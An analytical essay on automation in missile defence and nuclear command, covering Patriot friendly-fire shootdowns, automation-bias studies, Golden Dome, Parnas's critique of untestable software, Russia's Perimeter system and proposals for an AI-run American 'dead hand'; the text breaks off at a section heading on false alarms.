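Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shooting, writes in *Blue On Blue* that the screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The operators could have opened a tab that gave the track's speed, but the interceptors had been launched before anyone checked. Riggs relied on unnamed Army sources, whose description of the Tornado's classification contradicts the British inquiry, so the details need some caution. They may still be the best available,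 since he reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

The track's speed might have revealed the mistake if the track was the jet, but a false track might have shown a plausible speed for a missile. In either case, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Their radars were of the same type and ran the same kind of software, so their errors were unlikely to be independent.

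Riggs also describes another battery, about 100 miles to the south, whose screen displayed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its crew had orders to launch, but they were further from the front and had time to examine the flight data, so they held their fire. The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down White. Its officers had the authority to shoot but did nothing, because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

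### Nine missiles and two aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the invasion. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The panel called this a substantial success, but noted that the missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. The record also included the two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down and a third incident, in which the crew of an American plane mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

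Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per friendly flight or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. But two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, destroyed a friendly plane. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny chance of misclassifying each flight meant that a large share of Patriot's engagements hit friendly planes.

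The panel found that the encrypted identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries were poorly connected to the radar planes and Aegis ships that could have corrected their errors. Their "largely automatic" way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky crowded with friendly aircraft. The panel wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

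Hawley doubts that more oversight will help much without better crews. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and he argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army changed its training after 2003, and trainees now learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

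The mistakes also weakened the defence. After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Friendly fire of this kind has continued. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that all six crew members survived. Early reports disagreed about the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points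 to the Peril of AI* leaned towards a Patriot but mentioned a newspaper report that blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. If a fighter pilot was responsible, the incident is weak evidence about automation.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that crews sometimes trust a machine too much, but not how often. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to measure this with a task much like a Patriot crew's. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail.

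After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

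People changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, rose to 25% among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People also changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser was well tested, and less often when they had done well during practice.

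Changing an answer was often sensible, however, because the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. The curve measures how readily people defer to a machine and only indirectly how often they defer when they shouldn't.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, where a careful person could spot wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also considered how well tested the AI was said to be, whereas the civilians hardly did.

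The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is hard to use because it appears to include people who had nothing to change, since their first answer already agreed with the advice. The groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar.

Training probably does help, but the 8% rate can't be assumed to hold for a real battery. The cadets saw a picture and committed to an answer before receiving advice, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only an icon. The cadets could also hesitate without putting lives at risk. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality, so operators of a very reliable system may be the least attentive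 when it fails.

### Why Golden Dome leaves so little time

Golden Dome is meant to connect existing defences such as Patriot and Aegis to new satellites and interceptors. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* puts the programme's cost at $185 billion. The most ambitious part of the programme would destroy enemy missiles from orbit within minutes of launch.

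The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides an intercontinental missile's flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and finally falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. In *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026), Lamb, who chaired the 2025 study, puts the boost phase at about three minutes and the final fall at about 30 seconds.

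A missile is easiest to find during its boost phase, because the exhaust is bright and the warhead is still attached. An earlier study for the same society, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*, identified the short time available as the main difficulty, since detection, decision, launch and interception must all happen before the engines stop.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and satellites need 60 seconds to detect the launch and establish a track. An interceptor 500 kilometres away that averages five kilometres per second needs another 100 seconds to arrive, which leaves 20 seconds for the decision. If software decided instantly, the same interceptor could start from 600 kilometres away, and each satellite would cover 44% more area. Automation could therefore reduce the number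 of satellites needed as well as the delay, which matters because cost may be the programme's main problem.

Hawley quotes an older American law that barred federal agencies from developing boost-phase defences that could fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." Under such a rule, someone with enough authority would have to approve the shot within the 20 seconds.

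Better software would not change most of the physical limits on missile defence. According to a Congressional Budget Office estimate reported in Scientific American, stopping ten missiles launched almost together would take about 7,800 interceptor satellites. So many are needed because satellites in low orbits keep moving, and most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said he will not build the orbital interceptors unless they prove affordable and can be produced in large numbers.

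The American Physical Society's study considered only an attack by North Korea, with either one missile or ten fired in quick succession. It excluded the larger and more sophisticated Russian and Chinese forces. Even so, it judged the capabilities of current American defences to be low and likely to stay low for 15 years. The United States had by then spent about $400 billion on missile defence without fielding a system shown to work against a realistic intercontinental attack. The study concluded that the interceptors now in Alaska and California could not reliably stop "more than the simplest attacks", as quoted in *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk for one of the society's meetings. The study first appeared in 2022, before Golden Dome existed, and new tracking satellites may improve on some of its assumptions, but they will not lengthen the boost phase.

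### What the programme wants to automate

Guetlein said in August 2026 that Golden Dome needs AI to combine data from many kinds of sensor, make sense of it quickly, choose the best weapon for each threat, guide the shot and check whether it worked (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, also says that interceptors must be integrated with AI to cope with the speed of new missiles.

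Another motive for automation is to reduce the number of personnel needed. In Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026), Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, says that AI and autonomy will play a larger role, partly in an automated network that links sensors to weapons. An Army general told GovConWire that he wanted more remotely operated equipment with fewer operators. This is in tension with the Defense Science Board's 2005 call for more operator involvement. The two aims are compatible only if the remaining operators are better trained and have fewer distractions.

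Golden Dome's schedule is tight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* describes a plan to demonstrate the command software to the president first, then connect interceptors to it in 2027. Guetlein expects to deliver the president's requested capabilities in the summer of 2028.

He wants operators to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to choose more as a fight speeds up. This would resolve Hawley's complaint that Patriot's automatic mode is all or nothing. It could also lead to a repeat of the accident that killed White. On Hawley's account, the immediate cause was that an officer forgot or did not know which mode his batteries were in. Having more settings gives operators more ways to be wrong about the current one, and they would be increasing the automation when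 they were busiest.

Emil Michael argued on a podcast that machines should have more autonomy where a mistake would do less harm. Hawley's history supports this. Safeguard's logic was reasonable at the edge of space but became dangerous when the Army moved it into busy airspace. But the risk depends on the surroundings at the time as well as on the weapon. A laser that shoots down drones over a desert base becomes more dangerous when a rescue helicopter arrives. A warhead coasting through space has no airliners near it, whereas a rocket in its boost phase might be carrying a satellite or astronauts.

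### Whether a language model belongs in fire control

Officials usually say "AI" without specifying which kind, and the kind matters. Fire control, which means aiming and timing a shot, is numerical calculation. A program estimates where a target is, predicts where it will be, compares the prediction with the next radar return and corrects its estimate. It repeats this cycle many times a second and has to finish each one on time.

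A language model is badly suited to this task. Its answers vary, it produces them piece by piece in a variable amount of time, and specialised programs already do the calculation faster. Using a language model to decide when to call each of those programs would, in a 20-second window, add delay and a new source of error to a chain that can run without it. Assigning interceptors to missiles is also a mathematical problem with established methods.

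Planning is a more promising use of AI. Before an attack, a model could help decide where to station interceptors, write test scenarios, or search months of sensor records for false tracks like those that troubled the crews in Kuwait. It could also help engineers write and check the fire-control software. During an attack, it might support decisions by summarising the situation for commanders. An official quoted by GovConWire similarly expects AI to "rapidly present options to decision-makers". But an officer with seconds to choose among those options would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

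### Parnas's argument about untestable software

The idea of a national missile shield run by computers and the best-known argument against trusting one are both four decades old. In June 1985 David Parnas, a leading software engineer who had long consulted on military software, resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on computing for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, known as "Star Wars". His objection was technical, and he explained it in a group of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

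Parnas began by arguing that software, unlike most engineered products, can't be assumed to work in cases that fall between those tested. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it holds fifteen, because small changes in load have small effects. But one wrong digit in a program can change everything it does, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. In practice, programmers make software reliable by using it, finding the faults and correcting them.

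The designers of a missile defence system cannot know in advance how the enemy's missiles and decoys will behave, or which parts of the defence will have been destroyed. They cannot stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real battle would be over in half an hour, leaving no time to fix the software. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody could have good reason to rely on it beforehand, so the United States could not safely give up its nuclear deterrent. He did not think AI would help, because the AI programs of the time followed rules of thumb taken from human experts, and he considered them even less predictable than ordinary software.

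The Eastport Study Group, another group of Pentagon advisers, gave the main official reply at the end of 1985. It agreed that the centralised designs then on offer would not work, but it thought the software was feasible if each battle station could fight largely by itself, with only loose coordination. The group accepted that two stations might waste shots on the same missile, because the programs would be simpler and engineers could learn about the whole system by testing a few stations. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed to the American telephone network as evidence that huge, reliable systems were possible. Other supporters said that even an imperfect shield could deter an attacker who could not tell which missiles would get through.

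Parnas's critics had a point about deterrence, which weakens his conclusion but doesn't answer his argument about testing. The comparison with the telephone network is weaker, because engineers had improved that network through decades of daily use and nobody was trying to destroy it. Separate stations need to share data to tell warheads from decoys, and if they all run the same program, they can all make the same mistake. This happened on a small scale in 2003, when Patriot batteries confirmed each other's false missile.

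In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding (2024), writing about software and military accidents, cites an investigation of the failure. The battery's software counted time in tenths of a second, which a computer cannot store exactly in binary. The tiny error grew while the system ran, and after 100 hours the clock was off by about a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for the Scud nearly 700 metres from the right place. The designers had not expected a battery to run for so long without a restart. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

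In 2003, a general told Riggs that he was comfortable with the newest Patriot because of its many test shots. Soldiers in Kuwait then saw false missiles on their screens that they had never seen in training, and the manufacturer's trainer on site could not reproduce them. Parnas would have predicted this. But the same system stopped nine out of nine missiles, partly because engineers had spent the previous twelve years correcting what had gone wrong in 1991.

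His argument therefore has less force against Golden Dome's short-range layers, because Patriot and Aegis crews keep facing real missiles and engineers keep learning from the results. It remains strong for the defence against intercontinental missiles, which has never faced an attack. The competition for orbital interceptors requires companies to prove that their weapons work in space and then as part of the whole system. Simulations are also much better than in 1985, and engineers can now use software to prove that some programs meet their specifications. But all of these methods test only for what the designers thought of. Machine learning adds a dependence on training data, and nobody has recordings of a Chinese or North Korean nuclear attack with its decoys. A handful of successful flight tests also cannot establish a very low failure rate.

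### When a wrong shot is worth the risk

The best argument for automatic interception is that a wrongly fired interceptor usually does much less harm than a missed warhead, so a defender should accept many false shots to avoid one miss. This argument does not depend on reliable software. Hawley, despite his criticism, agrees that people could not cope with a mass missile attack without a high level of automation.

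Counting only deaths, firing an interceptor is worthwhile when *p* × *k* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the probability that a track is a real warhead, *k* is the chance that the interceptor destroys it, *L* is the number of people the warhead would kill, and *C* is the number a mistaken shot would kill. According to the American Physical Society's study, one nuclear warhead over a large city could kill a million people. If an interceptor works half the time and a mistaken shot would bring down an airliner with 300 people on board, firing is worthwhile once the probability of a real warhead exceeds about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

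The threshold for firing is higher with conventional missiles. If a missile that gets through kills 28 people, as at Dhahran, a mistaken shot kills a two-man aircrew, and the interceptor works nine times in ten, then firing is justified when the probability that the target is a missile exceeds about 7%. Nine of Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003 (82%) were against real missiles, so by this crude measure firing was easily justified overall.

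That calculation does not excuse the two bad shots, because it compares only firing and not firing. Often a crew can wait a few seconds and check, as the crew that spared the second F/A-18 did. Automation is much easier to defend when a delay would mean missing the target than when automation only saves an operator the trouble of looking.

The calculation also treats each shot separately, though a defender has a limited stock of interceptors. Software that fires at anything with a one-in-1,700 chance of being a warhead could use them all on decoys or false radar returns before the real attack arrived. An enemy who learned what triggers the software could deliberately cause it to fire and use up the interceptors.

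A mistaken shot can affect more than the people in the target's path. If an orbital interceptor destroyed a Chinese rocket carrying astronauts, China might reasonably regard that as an attack. Interceptors fired from Alaska at a supposed North Korean missile could appear on Russia's early-warning radars, and Russian officers would then have a few minutes to identify them.

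## Automatic retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and an American proposal for one

In January 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for ordering a nuclear strike even after an American attack had killed the Soviet leaders. Most of the evidence from people who worked on it suggests that officers in a bunker would have made the final decision, though popular accounts of this "Dead Hand" often describe a machine that would have fired by itself. In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own version with AI. Their system could fire on a warning alone, earlier in an attack than Perimeter could, and much of the case against it comes from that difference.

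### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners feared a decapitation strike, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their communications before they can order retaliation. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes a system designed for this case, which uses two separate orders. When the early-warning system detects an attack, the leaders can issue a "preliminary command", which allows a launch order to pass through the network but doesn't launch anything itself. If the launch order doesn't come, a command post can issue it alone, provided that its officers have lost contact with the leadership and have confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

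Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only one of several systems for carrying the launch order to the weapons. It uses a few command rockets in heavily protected silos, each with a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. The rockets broadcast the order as they fly over the country, and any silo missiles that survived the attack launch without any action by their crews. Later versions can also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

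According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), Perimeter detected explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. That makes an accident much less likely than with a system that reacts to a warning. A satellite fault might lead Soviet leaders to issue the preliminary command, but it could not also produce a pressure wave and radiation and cut communications with Moscow.

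Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who doubted a warning could issue the preliminary command and wait, knowing that the rockets would stay in their silos unless there were explosions, and that retaliation would follow a real attack even if he was dead. A former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, quoted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, praised the system for taking sole responsibility away from senior politicians. Giving leaders a reason to wait is the best argument for delegating a launch decision, but it holds only if the system itself waits for explosions before launching.

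The Soviet military also prepared to fire sooner. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, told an American interviewer in 1992 that the Soviets' main objective was to be able to launch as soon as they detected American missiles. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site.

### What the officers had to decide

Korobushin is also the best source for the claim that the system was fully automatic. In the record of his interview in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, he said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was off and for use only in a crisis. The record is a summary written from notes,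 so the exact wording may not be his.

Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter and was the source for Bruce Blair's 1993 disclosure of the system, gave a different account. According to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), Yarynich later made clear that people in a protected command post would make the final decision. The surviving missiles would then launch automatically on a signal from the command rockets.

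A Soviet memo supports Yarynich's account. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence-industry department, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. He would have had no reason to complain if Perimeter already worked that way. Under the proposal, the leaders would have switched the system to automatic when war seemed imminent and told the enemy that they had done so.

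Popular accounts tend to omit this distinction. Colonel Mikhail Timoshenko wrote in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a later post on the American blog that summarised his article, notes that some people believe the designers considered the sensors but never included them.

Podvig doubts that the officers' part matters much. If their job is to issue the order when a set of conditions is met, he asks, what difference does it make whether an operator turns the key on seeing a red light or a circuit does it for him? The officers would probably know little more than that Moscow was silent and instruments had registered explosions, so they would struggle to spot a mistake. They could still wait, try another radio channel or refuse. Soviet rocket officers had shown such caution in the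 1970s, when their central command post sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure, because the others recognised the error.

Podvig worries more about automation at the start of the process, when people assess the warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Officers who act automatically at that point provide little protection, even though they are formally in the loop.

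The United States guarded against decapitation in another way. Blair (1993) wrote that American commanders had traditionally had the authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He called this the country's version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry". Delegating authority this way needs no automation, but it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake or on purpose.

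### Present status

Russia appears to have kept Perimeter running. In September 2026 Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system*, a joint investigation with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, described a huge upgrade to Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the bunker and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

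Podvig accepts the evidence of an upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia never deactivated the system. He points to a poster found by the Dossier Center that gives a history of the military unit that runs the bunker. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, also said in 2018 that Perimeter was working and had been improved. Timoshenko's claim that Russia took it off duty in 1995 may describe a temporary change or be wrong.

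It is less clear whether the system can now fire without the officers. Retired Major General Viktor Khalin, who worked on the modernisation, has written that it can operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. A person makes the final decision in automated mode, but in automatic mode the launch sequence can run without one once the leaders have switched it on. Podvig says that this capability existed in the 1980s too. Khalin is describing what the equipment can do, and there is no public evidence that Russia has ever used the automatic mode.

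### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that new weapons are leaving American leaders too little time to respond. Submarine-launched missiles had already cut warning time to about 15 minutes, and a RAND engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low, take indirect routes and may escape detection. An enemy could first use them to destroy the communications a president needs to order retaliation.

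The American proposal rests on the premise that deterrence depends on the enemy's belief that he cannot prevent retaliation. If Russia or China came to think that a surprise attack could kill the president or disable the command system, a first strike would look less suicidal. Making retaliation certain is meant to remove the temptation to strike first.

Lowther and McGiffin discuss three ways to do this without AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its enemies, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. The fourth option is an AI-based system that would detect an attack, select a response from a list the president had approved in advance, and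 direct forces to carry it out. They write that it would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch" because it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

They were less certain than their title suggests. They called AI "no panacea", noted that software cannot learn nuclear war by repetition as it learned the board game Go, and said that America's choice of option was not their primary concern. The idea still drew immediate opposition. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described it as giving AI control over the launch button, and O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

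Five years later they returned with a firmer and more detailed version, Lowther and McGiffin (2024), *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. After an election, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would then have two modes:

- In manual mode, software would process warning data faster and show the president the response closest to the one chosen in peacetime.
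- In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest response on the list and authorise the launch.

During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy that it was on. Wherever the system used AI, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before their assessment went forward. If they disagreed, a person would step in.

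Part of the proposal is sensible regardless of one's view of AI. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president might first face the decision in a real crisis. A president could rehearse and record his preferences without connecting them to any missiles. Manual mode is also a form of decision support, which carries the risks of automation bias but not of an automatic launch.

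They say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority because the president has selected every response. But the president would have decided only how to respond to each kind of attack, and in automatic mode the software would determine whether an attack was happening and which kind it was. American law now calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

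### Submarines and the need for speed

Hidden submarines weaken the case for both automatic launch and launch under attack. Faster missiles do not make the submarines easier to find, and if the submarines can retaliate hours or days later, a president does not need to fire within six minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, regard stronger second-strike forces, which can retaliate after an attack, as the surest protection against the pressures that make automation tempting.

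Lowther and McGiffin concede that such forces could deter, but object that relying on them means accepting many American deaths in the first strike, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and damage to its weapons and communications. The point about deaths is weak, because a retaliatory missile does not stop warheads already in flight. It might destroy weapons the enemy has held back, but a system designed to deter by making retaliation certain can do so without firing early.

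Losing the leaders is a more serious problem, because submarine crews need an order, and an attack that killed the president and destroyed the transmitters might prevent one from reaching them. This is a reason to build communications that survive an attack and to settle in advance who takes command. At most, it justifies an American version of Perimeter, in which officers wait for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact before they act, and it does not justify launching on a warning.

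AI would also do little about the weapons that worry Lowther and McGiffin most. If a cruise missile escapes detection, even fast software has no data on it to process. Better sensors, or software that finds faint tracks in their data, might help, but neither has to be connected to a launch system.

### False alarms and sabotage

Lowther and McGiffin would guard against an irreversible launch on a false alarm mainly by requiring several algorithms to agree. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up.

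How well that works depends on whether the algorithms make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three algorithms misjudges 1% of misleading signals. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on one in a million such signals. If a tenth of each algorithm's errors come from a shared cause, such as corrupt satellite data or a gap in the training examples, the rate rises to about one in a thousand. Different designs do not help much when all the algorithms rely on the same data, and no one has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test them on.

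Radar would be a more independent check on the satellites, and Lowther and McGiffin want to keep the rule that both must confirm a launch. But radar can confirm an intercontinental missile only about ten minutes after launch. Waiting that long would use up much of the time automation is supposed to save, and the six-minute missile they describe would already have landed.

Another weakness of their matching method is that a program that picks the closest scenario will always find one, even if the attack resembles nothing the president considered. It might match a single missile launched by a rogue crew to a limited Russian strike. Engineers could require a minimum closeness for a match, but Lowther and McGiffin do not propose one.

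If an accidental nuclear war would be about as bad as a deliberate one, automatic mode is worthwhile only if it prevents more attacks than it causes. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an enemy attack is 1 in 1,000, and that switching to automatic mode halves it. The chance of a mistaken launch during that crisis then has to be below 1 in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to run about 6,000 simulated crises without a false launch, and the result would hold only if the simulations resembled real crises. Submarines already deter most of the attacks that the system might prevent, so the acceptable chance of a mistaken launch is even lower.

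An enemy might also try to disable the system before attacking, and a third country or a terrorist group could feed it false data to start a war between others. Announcing that the system is on, as Lowther and McGiffin recommend, would tell everyone when such interference would work. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, in which many players who could hack the other side's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack.

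Requiring all the algorithms to agree makes it harder for a hacker to cause a launch, since he has to corrupt every algorithm or the data they share. But it also helps a hacker who wants to prevent a launch, because corrupting one algorithm is enough to create a disagreement and return the decision to a person, perhaps with a minute left. That is a fairly safe way to fail, but retaliation is no longer certain, which was the purpose of the system. Accepting a majority vote instead would make this kind of sabotage harder and a false launch more likely.

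Perimeter is less vulnerable to deception because an enemy would have to imitate nuclear explosions as well as cut communications. An enemy could still try to destroy the system, which is presumably why Russia has built a heavily reinforced site for it inside a mountain.

### The value of a threat that nobody can withdraw

A state that has just suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by retaliating, and an enemy who knows this may doubt that it will. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, provided that the other driver can still steer. Automating the launch commits a state to its threat in a similar way, because software carries out the threat whatever the consequences, unless its programmers make it take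 them into account.

The benefit of automating retaliation depends on how much an attacker already doubted that it would happen. An attacker has reason to hold back if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance of retaliation, *L* is what he would lose from it and *G* is what he hopes to gain. If *L* is a thousand times *G*, even a 1-in-500 chance of retaliation is enough. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% therefore does little more to deter an attack on the United States itself. Automation could matter more for threats that sound like bluffs, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a smaller country.

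The threat also has to be public. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), a comment on Perimeter from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, takes its title from a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove* about the futility of hiding such a weapon. Soviet secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant mainly to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait before retaliating.

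Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. The first version of the warning does not mention nuclear weapons. In later versions, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO ignores the warning. In some of these, Putin keeps control of the launch decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

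The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. Everyone read the vague warning and then one of the two nuclear threats, assigned at random. People who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20%, compared with 10.9%).

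That version included a sentence telling people that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 British members of Parliament read all three versions of the revised scenario. They put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons at 39.1% if the system was automated and 38.5% if it was not. They also did not see a significantly higher risk of accidents with automation. Yet their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the nuclear threat was automated, or roughly ten MPs.

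Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for a machine that nobody can bargain with, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down. Either is possible, but the finding is fragile because the difference was only 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale and was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. The results on credibility from the public are stronger evidence, though the public would not make the decision.

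The scenario also removed the biggest obstacle to such a threat by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. In reality, a government would not let its enemies inspect the code, and it would have strong reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this, and they oppose building such systems. Their results give limited support to the idea that automation can help an aggressor coerce others. The results are less relevant to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, because a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country is already much easier to believe.

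Automatic retaliation is both more credible and more dangerous because it removes a person who could refuse to launch. Suppose an officer would refuse in 30% of real attacks, out of horror or doubt, and in 90% of false alarms, because something looked wrong. Replacing him with a machine that launches on every alarm raises the chance of retaliation after a real attack from 70% to 100%, but it also raises the chance of launching on a false alarm from 10% to 100%. The officer cannot refuse only the false alarms, because he cannot be sure which ones are false. A secret override would keep some of the safety, but it would make the threat a bluff that an enemy might discover.

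The danger of losing control depends on what triggers the launch. Perimeter's conditions would be almost impossible to meet by accident. An American system in automatic mode would react to signals that satellites and radars can misread. Putin's imaginary system would have to recognise NATO strike aircraft over a battlefield, but a Patriot battery in Kuwait could not reliably tell an allied aircraft from a missile.

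## The false missile alarms of 1979 to 1995 and the arithmetic of rare events

Between 1979 and 1995, exercise data, a broken chip, sunlight and a research rocket each set off a warning of nuclear attack. People recognised all four as false, so writers on AI and nuclear weapons often cite them as a reason to keep a human in charge. But the alarms also illustrate a problem for both people and software. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system may produce mostly false warnings, and nobody can run enough tests to prove that it can be trusted on its own.

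*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how American officers sorted false warnings from possible attacks. The two senators had investigated the 1980 alarms for the Armed Services Committee. Duty officers at four command posts first compared their data in a telephone call known as a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, another 147 about possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences.

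### Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

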